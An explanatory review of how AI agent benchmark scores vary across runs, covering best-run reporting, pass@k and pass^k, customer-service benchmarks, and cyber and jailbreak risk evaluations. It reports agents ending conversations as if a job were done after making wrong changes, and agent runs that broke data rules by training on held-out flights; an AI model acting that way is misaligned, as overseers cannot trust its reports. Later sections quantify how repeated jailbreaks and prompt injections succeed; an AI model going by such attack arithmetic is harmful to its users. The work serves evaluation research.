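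*AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one GLM-5.1 configuration on the same 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Most of the variation in its overall score came from whether it completed those 16 cases, and much less came from the judges' ratings of its work.

### Reporting the best of several runs

An evaluator can raise a score without any selector by running the benchmark several times and publishing only the highest result. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 settings for normality, and 11 passed. The table uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

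| Runs made | Average excess of the best run over the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |

Suppose two developers test identical agents, and one publishes the score from a single run while the other publishes the best score from five. The second developer will report the higher score five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest.

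Best-of-n chooses an attempt for each task without using the grader, and users benefit from that choice. A developer who publishes the best of several runs chooses between total scores after grading. This raises the score much less, because the chosen run keeps all its failures. For DeepSWE-preview, the best of five runs would score about 36%, compared with a pass@5 of 52.9%. Users get none of this gain, because their next attempt still has an average 34.4% chance of success. Publishing the best run is also harder to detect, since that run did make one attempt per task and the developer could truthfully label it "single attempt".

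This inflation can happen unintentionally. If a team tries five equally good versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is inflated in the same way. So are competitors' scores in a comparison table that uses the best published result for each, as xAI's did for Grok 4.6.

Averaging all runs avoids the problem, but other summaries can give different scores. For each task, the main table of *Accelerate Bench* uses the attempt with the median reward of the three. This gives the agent Hy3 a score of 9.8%, while the mean of its three runs is 11.8%.

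Keeping the best result makes sense when someone wants the result itself. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. They scored each program by how often it ranked a late flight above a punctual one, using a million flights the agents never saw. The median program scored 0.741. Making three attempts and keeping the program that did best on a separate set of flights raised this to 0.749. Because there is only one task, this is ordinary best-of-3, and the team can use the selected program.

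The same three attempts did not reliably show which agent was better. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model by their average over three runs, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

Publishing the top-scoring run without reading its code would also have meant publishing a result that broke the task's data rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke these rules, for instance by training on flights reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. The top run scored 0.829, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.770.

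### Which tasks, and how each attempt turned out

The variation described so far comes from luck in each attempt at a fixed set of tasks. The choice of tasks is a second source of error, because people usually read a score as evidence about similar work elsewhere. A different set of 500 software issues would have given a different score even if luck had played no part in the attempts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this division for language models, and Milletarì and Kundu extended it to agents whose tasks fall into groups. If a benchmark has M tasks drawn at random from a larger population, and the agent makes N attempts at each, the variance of its score is

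τ²/M + q/(MN)

Here τ² is the variance of p across the population of tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p). Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding attempts at the same tasks shrinks only the second.

DeepSWE-preview's results in R2E-Gym are enough to estimate both τ² and q. With one attempt per task, their sum is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226, which gives a total standard error of 2.1 points on 500 tasks. The attempts account for the measured variation between runs of 1.5 points, which implies a q of 0.1125. The remaining 0.113 is τ², which also contributes about 1.5 points.

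| Runs of all 500 tasks | Error from attempts | Error from choice of tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

Ten runs take ten times as many attempts as one and remove only about a quarter of the total error. Using the same number of attempts to try 5,000 different tasks once each would reduce the total error to 0.7 points.

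Evaluators can badly overstate their precision if they count repeated attempts at a task as separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with an average score of 48%. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, and most of that error would remain no matter how many more attempts evaluators made at the same tasks.

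The division provides another argument against temperature 0. Miller imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets every question with a chance above 50% right and the rest wrong. This removes the variance due to luck in the attempts but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one attempt per question stays the same, and repeating the attempts can no longer reduce it.

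The formula assumes that tasks are independent draws, but benchmark tasks rarely are. For example, an agent may find several issues from the same software project all easy or all hard. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. And if a benchmark's tasks are unlike a user's work, running more attempts or adding more tasks of the same kind won't give a better estimate of how the agent will do on that work.

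### How many runs does a two-point difference take?

If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points and each agent gets one run, an agent whose true average is two points lower than another's will still score higher about 17% of the time. Under the same conditions, the scores of two identical agents will differ by two points or more about 35% of the time.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for a more reliable comparison:

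n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equal agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, the result is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs, or 9,000 attempts for the two together. A one-point difference takes 36 runs each, because halving the difference quadruples the number.

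Nine runs are enough to show which agent is better on these 500 tasks. To conclude that it is better at this kind of work, an evaluator must also allow for the choice of tasks. Both agents face the same ones, so a hard selection lowers both scores and partly cancels out when the evaluator compares them task by task. How much cancels depends on whether the agents find the same tasks hard. Miller gives the number of tasks needed as

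M = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 2q/N) / Δ²

where ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' success probabilities. (This version assumes that q and N are the same for both agents.) Using the values for DeepSWE-preview and fixing M at 500 gives the number of runs:

| Correlation between the agents' success probabilities | Runs per agent to detect two points |
|---|---|
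| Only these 500 tasks matter (ω² = 0) | 9 |
| 0.95 | 16 |
| 0.90 | about 80 |
| 0.50 | No number is enough |

In the last case, the smallest detectable difference would be about 4.2 points even with unlimited attempts, and detecting a two-point difference would take at least 2,200 tasks. Miller's own example, with a correlation of 0.5 and a three-point difference, gives 969 questions, but he mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω² when his assumptions make it 1/12. The corrected answer is about 730, which is still more tasks than SWE-bench Verified has.

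Extra runs are therefore most useful for comparing closely related agents, such as two versions of the same one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two models on SWE-bench Verified that had started training from the same point. The error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from variation between attempts. At that ratio, detecting a two-point difference takes 12 runs per agent by the formula above. With one attempt per task, the difference between Wang's two models was 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite significant. Averaging each model's results over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

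As a rule of thumb for published scores with one attempt per task, Wang, a researcher at Meta, suggests that the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to that of one model's score, √(s(1 − s)/M), where s is the score and M is the number of tasks. By this rule, two agents that score around 70% on SWE-bench Verified must differ by about four points for the difference to be significant. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, they must differ by nearly ten points.

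A significance test that leaves out a source of error will produce too many false positives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared one score from each of two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons appeared significant, when the significance level should have allowed only 5%.

An evaluator who has a fixed budget and wants only a precise average score should add new tasks before repeating old ones. But with one attempt per task, the evaluator cannot tell whether an agent that solved a task would solve it again.

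## What does pass^k measure, and how do agents score on it?

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It can differ widely between agents with the same pass@1. If pass@1 is 60%, pass^8 is 60% for an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks, but under 2% for an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task.

### Simulated customers and a database check

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents in *τ-bench*. They argued that pass@k suits code generation, where unit tests can pick out a good program, but that a company serving customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time.

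The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction the agent cannot see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent looks up and changes records through software tools and has to follow the shop's written policy.

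When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state. In Mei's case, the water bottle is being returned and nothing else has changed. The program also checks that the agent's messages contained the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course. A model plays Mei and words her request differently each time, so pass^k also reflects how well an agent handles different phrasings of the same request.

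Yao and colleagues point out that a correct database does not prove that the agent behaved correctly. An agent that made the return without asking Mei to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

GPT-4o was the best of the twelve models tested. It solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. That was still far above the roughly 2% it would have scored if it had a 61.2% chance of solving each task, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

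### Estimating pass^k from n attempts

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate

pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) counts the groups of k attempts that contain only successes, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that have no failures. This is the pass@k calculation with successes and failures exchanged, and it is unbiased for the same reason.

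In the four-task example from the first section, the agent made five attempts at each task.

| Task | Successes in 5 attempts | Pass^1 | Pass^2 | Pass^3 | Pass^4 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 25% |

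Pass^1 is the same as pass@1. Dividing pass^2 by pass^1 gives the chance that an agent that has just solved a randomly chosen task would solve it again. Here that is 40/50, or 80%.

The plug-in estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, which can differ widely from the unbiased estimate. With eight successes in ten attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts contains no failures. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

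The plug-in figure looks more sensible, and it would be exactly right if p were 80%. But the number of successes varies from one set of ten attempts to the next. The table shows the results over many such sets when p is 80% and the true pass^8 is therefore 16.8%.

| Successes in 10 attempts | How often this happens | Plug-in estimate of pass^8 | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
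| 9 | 26.8% | 43.0% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 1.7% or less | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 28.7% | 16.8% |

The plug-in estimate is too high on average because p^k rises ever more steeply as p approaches 1, so a lucky set of attempts raises the estimate by more than an unlucky one lowers it. The curve for pass@k bends the other way, so its plug-in estimate is too low on average. Using plug-in estimates for both therefore makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

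When an agent attempts each task exactly k times, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of tasks it solved every time. Rupawalla's pass^8 scores on Bank-World, from eight attempts per task, are an example.

### Thinkingbox: twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

Later benchmarks kept combining simulated customers with database checks. In τ²-bench (2025), the customer can also act in the shared system. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built on the same idea in *One Success Isn't Reliability* with Thinkingbox, a test environment whose benchmark has 507 tasks at five invented companies: a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model.

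Each task begins with a fixed request that may leave out facts the agent needs. A small OpenAI model plays the user and reveals those facts only when the agent asks. At the end, a program compares the company's records with the one correct final state, and the attempt fails if any change is wrong, missing or unnecessary. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message, for example to make sure it doesn't reveal confidential information.

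In one task, a bank employee can read an administration system and, after a promotion, wants to make changes in it too. Under the bank's policy, a change of access level counts as a new access request. In one failed attempt, the agent looked up the policy, checked the employee's role and existing access, and then tried to grant the higher level directly. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access to that system. The agent told him he qualified for the higher level but never dealt with the error.

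The table shows six of the models. The column for tasks solved in all 20 attempts gives the unbiased pass^20 in brackets.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Solved 20 of 20 | Solved 1 to 19 times | Never solved | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 | 30.62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 82 (16.2%) | 358 | 67 | 22.00% |
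| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 38 (7.5%) | 415 | 54 | 10.93% |

Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one is zero for every task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. As a result, most of the published figures exceed the share of tasks solved every time. A task solved in 19 of 20 attempts adds nothing to the unbiased estimate but counts as 36% solved in the plug-in one. The two estimates differ by 5.4 points for GPT-5.4 but only 1.3 points for Astra, which has far fewer tasks with mixed results.

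Opus 5 is an exception. Its published score of 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507, but the plug-in estimate should be higher because it also adds something for the model's 160 mixed tasks. That addition would be close to zero only if hardly any of those tasks came close to 20 successes, so the published score is probably the plain count. It is safer to compare Opus 5 with the other models by using the counts for all of them.

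Opus 5's successes are unevenly spread across tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of solving each task on any attempt, it would solve a given task 20 times in a row with probability 0.665^20, or 0.03%, and would usually not do so for any of the 507 tasks. It did so for 241 of them, which account for about 71% of all its successful attempts.

Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by only one point in pass@1, so they would look nearly equal if a developer published only single-attempt scores. But Astra solved 231 tasks on every attempt, compared with 68 for Kimi. Astra also failed 147 tasks on every attempt, while Kimi failed only 31 that way. Kimi therefore solved, at least once, at least 116 of the tasks that Astra never solved.

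A company could give Astra only the kinds of request that it always handled correctly in testing. Kimi had mixed results on most requests, so staff would have to check nearly everything it did. Kimi would still be the better choice for someone with a perfect selector, which would pick a correct attempt whenever there was one.

An agent can succeed twenty times in a row on a task it sometimes fails. If its chance of success on each attempt is 90%, it has a 12% chance of succeeding on all twenty, and at 95% it has a 36% chance. Some of the "always solved" tasks therefore have a success rate per attempt below 100%, and the agent would sometimes fail them if it made more attempts.

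The small difference between Opus 5 and Astra in pass^20 is also inconclusive, since the 95% intervals for both run from about 43% to 51%. Both models ran at medium reasoning effort and might score differently at other settings. The gap between these two models and the rest is much too large to be sampling error, but Li and colleagues do not say what causes it.

### Consistent success and consistent failure

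Pass^k can be low because an agent is inconsistent or because it consistently fails. To measure consistency separately from ability, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from τ-bench's airline domain and from GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning.

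Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of successful runs. It is 100% if all five runs end the same way, 36% if one run differs from the other four and 4% if the split is three to two. In the four-task example, tasks A and D score 100% each, and tasks B and C score 36%, so the agent's outcome consistency is 68%.

Task D counts as perfectly consistent although the agent never solved it. An agent that failed every attempt would score 100% on consistency and zero on pass^k. On Thinkingbox, Astra's consistency score would be at least 75%, and 29 of those points would come from the 147 tasks it never solved. Tasks that always ended the same way would contribute only about 20 points to Kimi's score.

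This makes it hard to interpret Rabanser and colleagues' finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more. A simpler explanation is that weak models fail more consistently. A model with a 5% chance of success on every task scores 81% for consistency, while one with a 60% chance scores only 4%.

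The measure also tends to be too high when there are few attempts, because it too is a plug-in estimate. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task should score zero, but with five runs per task it would score 20% on average, because the runs will often split four to one or even five to none by luck.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. They also combined outcome consistency with other measures into an overall reliability score. The other measures include whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, whether it copes with faulty tools and reworded instructions, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

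That finding is weaker evidence about repeated success than it may seem, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score and the airline results rest on 26 tasks. The score's components also did not all improve together. Models' estimates of their overall chance of having succeeded became clearly more accurate, but on GAIA those estimates did not get better at separating successes from failures.

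Astra's and Opus 5's results on Thinkingbox suggest that outcome consistency may have improved since Rabanser and colleagues' study, whose newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the benchmarks also differ, so the higher consistency may not be due to newer models.

### Why an agent fails at a task it has already solved

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied why some attempts succeed and others fail. The agents they tested use a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard to complete tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Given ten attempts at each task, GPT-5 in the Agent S3 scaffold solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times. The researchers used the unbiased estimator.

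They then ran three attempts per task under different conditions to see which changes helped, starting with clearer instructions. In the table, the third column of figures shows what pass^3 would have been if the agent had been equally likely to succeed at every task.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Pass^3 with equal chances | Pass@1, clearer instructions | Pass^3, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
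| GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

Clearer instructions raised both scores for all three models. An ambiguous request has several reasonable readings, and an agent may choose a different one on each attempt, but the grader accepts only one. Some of an agent's apparent unreliability therefore comes from unclear tasks.

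However, this gain overstates how much clearer instructions would help users in practice. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had the instructions rewritten using the grader's own code, so they spelled out what the grader would check. A user can remove some ambiguity by writing carefully, but has no such code to consult.

For the second change, the researchers removed randomness by setting the temperature to 0 and using the kind of arithmetic that Thinking Machines developed to make a model's output repeatable. This raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, both small open models, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. For all three, pass^3 remained well below pass@1, so attempts at the same task still sometimes ended differently.

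One reason is that the computer does not behave identically on every attempt. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes to the desktop between attempts, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by about four points, which could be due to chance, and Kimi's hardly changed.

The third change was to let agents learn from earlier attempts. A model compared successful and failed attempts at a task and wrote a plan for the next ones. GPT-5's pass^3 with clear instructions rose from 57.6% to 65.1% after two rounds. Claude's fell at first and ended slightly below where it started. The researchers think Claude's tendency to solve tasks by writing code made its attempts harder for the reviewing model to follow.

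In a further experiment, a simulated user told agents after a failure what was still wrong and let them try again, up to five times. Kimi's pass^3 reached 63.4%, compared with 49.6% when it learned only that it had failed. In both procedures, the grader identified which attempts had failed. Good feedback can help agents succeed more consistently, but these scores do not apply to agents working without it.

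### How many repetitions?

A pass^k score means little without its k. The table shows how the chance of an unbroken run depends on the per-task success probability.

| Success probability p | k = 8 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

When k is large enough, pass^k is close to 0 for any task the agent sometimes fails. At k = 100, an agent that succeeds at a task 95% of the time scores almost the same on it as an agent that never succeeds. For large k, the overall score therefore depends on the tasks with p close to 1, just as pass@k for large k depends on those with p close to 0.

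Rankings can also change with k. GPT-5.4 leads Astra by seven points at k = 1 but trails it by twenty at k = 20. GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench, GPT-5's pass^10 on OSWorld and Kimi-K3's pass^20 on Thinkingbox can't be compared, because the tasks and the number of repetitions differ.

The right value of k depends on how the agent will be used. A business could set k to the number of times a job recurs in the period for which it wants no failures. If the agent prepares the same report every working day for four weeks, a k of 20 would fit. Evaluators with no particular use in mind can publish the whole curve of pass^k against k, as Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues do.

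### Twenty repetitions or twenty different jobs

An agent's chance of getting through k different jobs without a mistake can be much lower than its pass^k score.

An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others has a pass^20 of 50%. But its chance of completing 20 different tasks drawn at random is about one in a million, because all 20 would have to come from the half it can solve.

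Pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. The chance of completing k different tasks is the average of p, raised to the power k. Pass^k is never smaller than this, and the two are equal only if every task has the same p. For Opus 5 on Thinkingbox, the chance of 20 successes is 47.5% on one randomly chosen task and about one in 3,500 on 20 different ones. The gap is this large because its successes are concentrated on some of the tasks.

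Astra's large advantage over Kimi also disappears when the tasks are all different. Given 20 random tasks, Astra would complete all 20 about once in 48,000 tries and Kimi about once in 67,000. The chance of such a run depends only on pass@1, which is nearly equal for the two.

This weakens the original case for the metric. Yao and colleagues wanted agents to be consistent over millions of customer interactions, but most of those would be different requests from different people, and an agent with a high pass^8 could still fail a third of them. Pass^k does show whether two customers with the same request will get the same result, which matters for fairness and for planning which requests to automate.

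### Faulty tasks and invented facts

Because one failed attempt makes the whole series count as a failure, pass^k is very sensitive to failures that are not the agent's fault. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct attempts, a perfect agent's pass@1 falls only to 98%, but its pass^20 falls to 67%. Pass@k has the opposite weakness, since each extra attempt is another chance for the grader to wrongly accept a failure, and one accepted attempt counts as a success.

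Technical faults have the same effect. Thinkingbox counts an attempt as failed if the connection to the model breaks down. Li and colleagues examined 9,157 conversations for another purpose and found technical errors in 63, or 0.7%. If such errors occurred at random at that rate for every model, no agent's expected pass^20 could be above about 87%.

Errors in the tasks can distort scores even more. Researchers who checked τ-bench found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. If all 24 faulty tasks had been impossible to pass, even a perfectly reliable agent could have scored at most 52% on the full set.

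A wrong answer key lowers pass@1 and pass^k by the same amount, because a correct agent fails that task every time. An ambiguous task lowers pass^k more than pass@1. If a correct agent chooses the expected reading half the time, it scores 50% on that task under pass@1 but only 0.4% under pass^8. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all agents but outcome consistency did not reliably improve, possibly because many of the agents had been failing those tasks in the same way each time.

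A simulated user can also cause failures by making things up. Thinkingbox instructs its simulated users to state only facts from the task or the conversation. Li and colleagues used two language models to check 19,390 of these users' messages, and the models flagged 6.3% for an unsupported or contradictory claim. Two people who reviewed a sample agreed with only about half of the flags, but they agreed with the models on all 60 unflagged messages they checked. The true rate is therefore probably closer to 3%.

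The checkers flagged invented claims in about 9 of the simulated user's messages per 1,000 conversations with Opus 5, and about 53 per 1,000 with GPT-5.4. If half the flags are correct and each affects a different conversation, a series of 20 attempts has roughly a 40% chance of including an invented fact for GPT-5.4, compared with about 9% for Opus 5. Many of these facts will not change the outcome, and an agent may provoke them by asking badly chosen questions. But the simulated user could account for part of the difference between the two models' pass^20 scores.

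Real customers vary in ways that these simulations leave out. Thinkingbox's simulated users are patient, never change their minds and never misremember anything. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers different personalities, from confrontational to polite but easily distracted, and found that the agent's success rate on one task was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. Their customer-support experiment had only 19 conversations spread over five tasks, so chance could produce such a difference. Even so, an agent that handles a request 20 times out of 20 for a cooperative customer may fail with an impatient one.

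### How bad is a failure?

Pass^k counts an attempt as failed whether the agent hands the case to a person or refunds the wrong customer. A business may accept an agent that fails once in 20 attempts if the failure is a request for help, but reject it if the failure is an unauthorised payment.

Failures of the second kind are common on Thinkingbox, and a supervisor who read only the agent's closing message would mistake many of them for successes. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent tried at least once to change a record and then ended the conversation normally, as if the job were done. In 43%, the records contained a change that should not have been made, and in 25% a required change was missing.

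In 477 of the 507 tasks, the grader does not check what the agent tells the user, so an agent that updates every record correctly but gives the user the wrong date still passes.

Rabanser and colleagues measure severity separately. A language model reads the record of each attempt and looks for broken rules, such as changing an account without checking the customer's identity. It rates each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from one. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

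An average can hide the failures that matter most. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of its tasks and behaves perfectly in the rest has a safety score of 99%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a separate condition that an agent must meet. Their safety ratings depend on a language model's judgment, and nothing in the method establishes that one serious violation is as bad as four minor ones. A company could replace those weights with its own estimates of what each kind of mistake would cost.

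## Why do risk evaluations count success over several attempts?

Some evaluations test whether a model could cause harm, so success is a bad result. Developers and governments test whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it acts outside the limits that its operators set. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a model with strong hacking skills could cause severe harm if people misuse it or if it takes actions that nobody authorised.

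A single-attempt score can understate the danger from misuse, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is closer to such an attacker's real chance of success. Unlike most people who give an agent useful work, an intruder can easily tell which attempt succeeded, because he can see whether he got into the network.

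### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later version of the same model. The table shows what these rates imply if attempts are independent and the true rates are exactly 30% and 60%.

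| Attempts | At least one success, 30% per attempt | At least one success, 60% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 4 | 76% | 97% |
| 10 | 97% | 99.99% |

An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, because the probability that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. If the chance per attempt is 60%, four attempts are enough to reach 97%.

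Ten attempts are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and at 7% an attacker with ten attempts has only about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The rise from three successes to six could also be luck. If two equally capable versions made ten attempts each and had nine successes in total, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence that it was better because no model had finished that range before.

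One success more or less can noticeably change the forecast. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, while AISI's May report gave 3 of 10. The forecast chance of at least one success in ten new attempts is 89% with the first figure and 97% with the second.

Tests with few attempts are least reliable for ruling out a danger. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt, evaluators who run ten attempts will see no successes about 60% of the time. An attacker who made 100 attempts with the same model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

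The calculation may also understate the danger because it treats every attempt as starting from scratch. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average in April. A real intruder who failed after getting that far might keep their access and continue from there.

### Averages in cyber and biology tests

Many capability scores are average success rates per attempt, even when the model attempted each task several times. AISI runs recent models five times on each of its shorter hacking exercises and reports the average success rate, which was 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level exercises.

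AISI also estimates the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. An 80% threshold suits someone who wants dependable help, but an attacker who can make eight attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once even if each attempt has only a 20% chance. The attacker may therefore be able to complete tasks much longer than the published length.

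Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model against current software and hardware. The model's average success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 30% on medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like any pass@1 score, these averages don't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying.

Counting success over several attempts is harder to justify in biology. Someone following a model's laboratory advice may need weeks to find out that it was wrong, and can't practically try a hundred versions. The chance that at least one of many answers is correct overstates what this person gains, unless they have the expertise to recognise the correct one. Retrying can still help when a model refuses to answer, because anyone can tell an answer from a refusal.

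OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of refusals using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. One fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI scores the model by the share of these attacks it refuses, so the result is an average per attack.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

When an automated attacker can adjust its approach over several turns, OpenAI allows it up to n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

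A model's chance of resisting all n attacks is its pass^n, which equals 100% minus the attacker's pass@n. A model that resists 90% of independent attempts resists ten in a row only 35% of the time, so the attacker succeeds at least once in the other 65% of cases. An evaluator could therefore report the same model's resistance rate as 90% or 35%, depending on whether the rate covers one attempt or ten.

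For prompt injections, the system card reports an average per attack. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated test, up from 96.23%, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol. The following figures for repeated attacks come from applying the formula for independent attempts to OpenAI's averages, and OpenAI did not publish them.

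| Attacks | At least one success, 96.23% resisted | At least one success, 99.79% resisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 88% |

This is a large improvement. An attacker would need about 330 attacks for an even chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with about 18 before. But 99.79% is not close to complete protection for an agent that meets hundreds of attacks.

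The table assumes that every attack has the same chance of success, but the average could also be 99.79% if a few attacks nearly always worked and the rest never did. In that case, repeating a failed attack would achieve nothing, while an attacker who found one that worked could reuse it until OpenAI fixed the weakness.

### Unwanted actions by the agent itself

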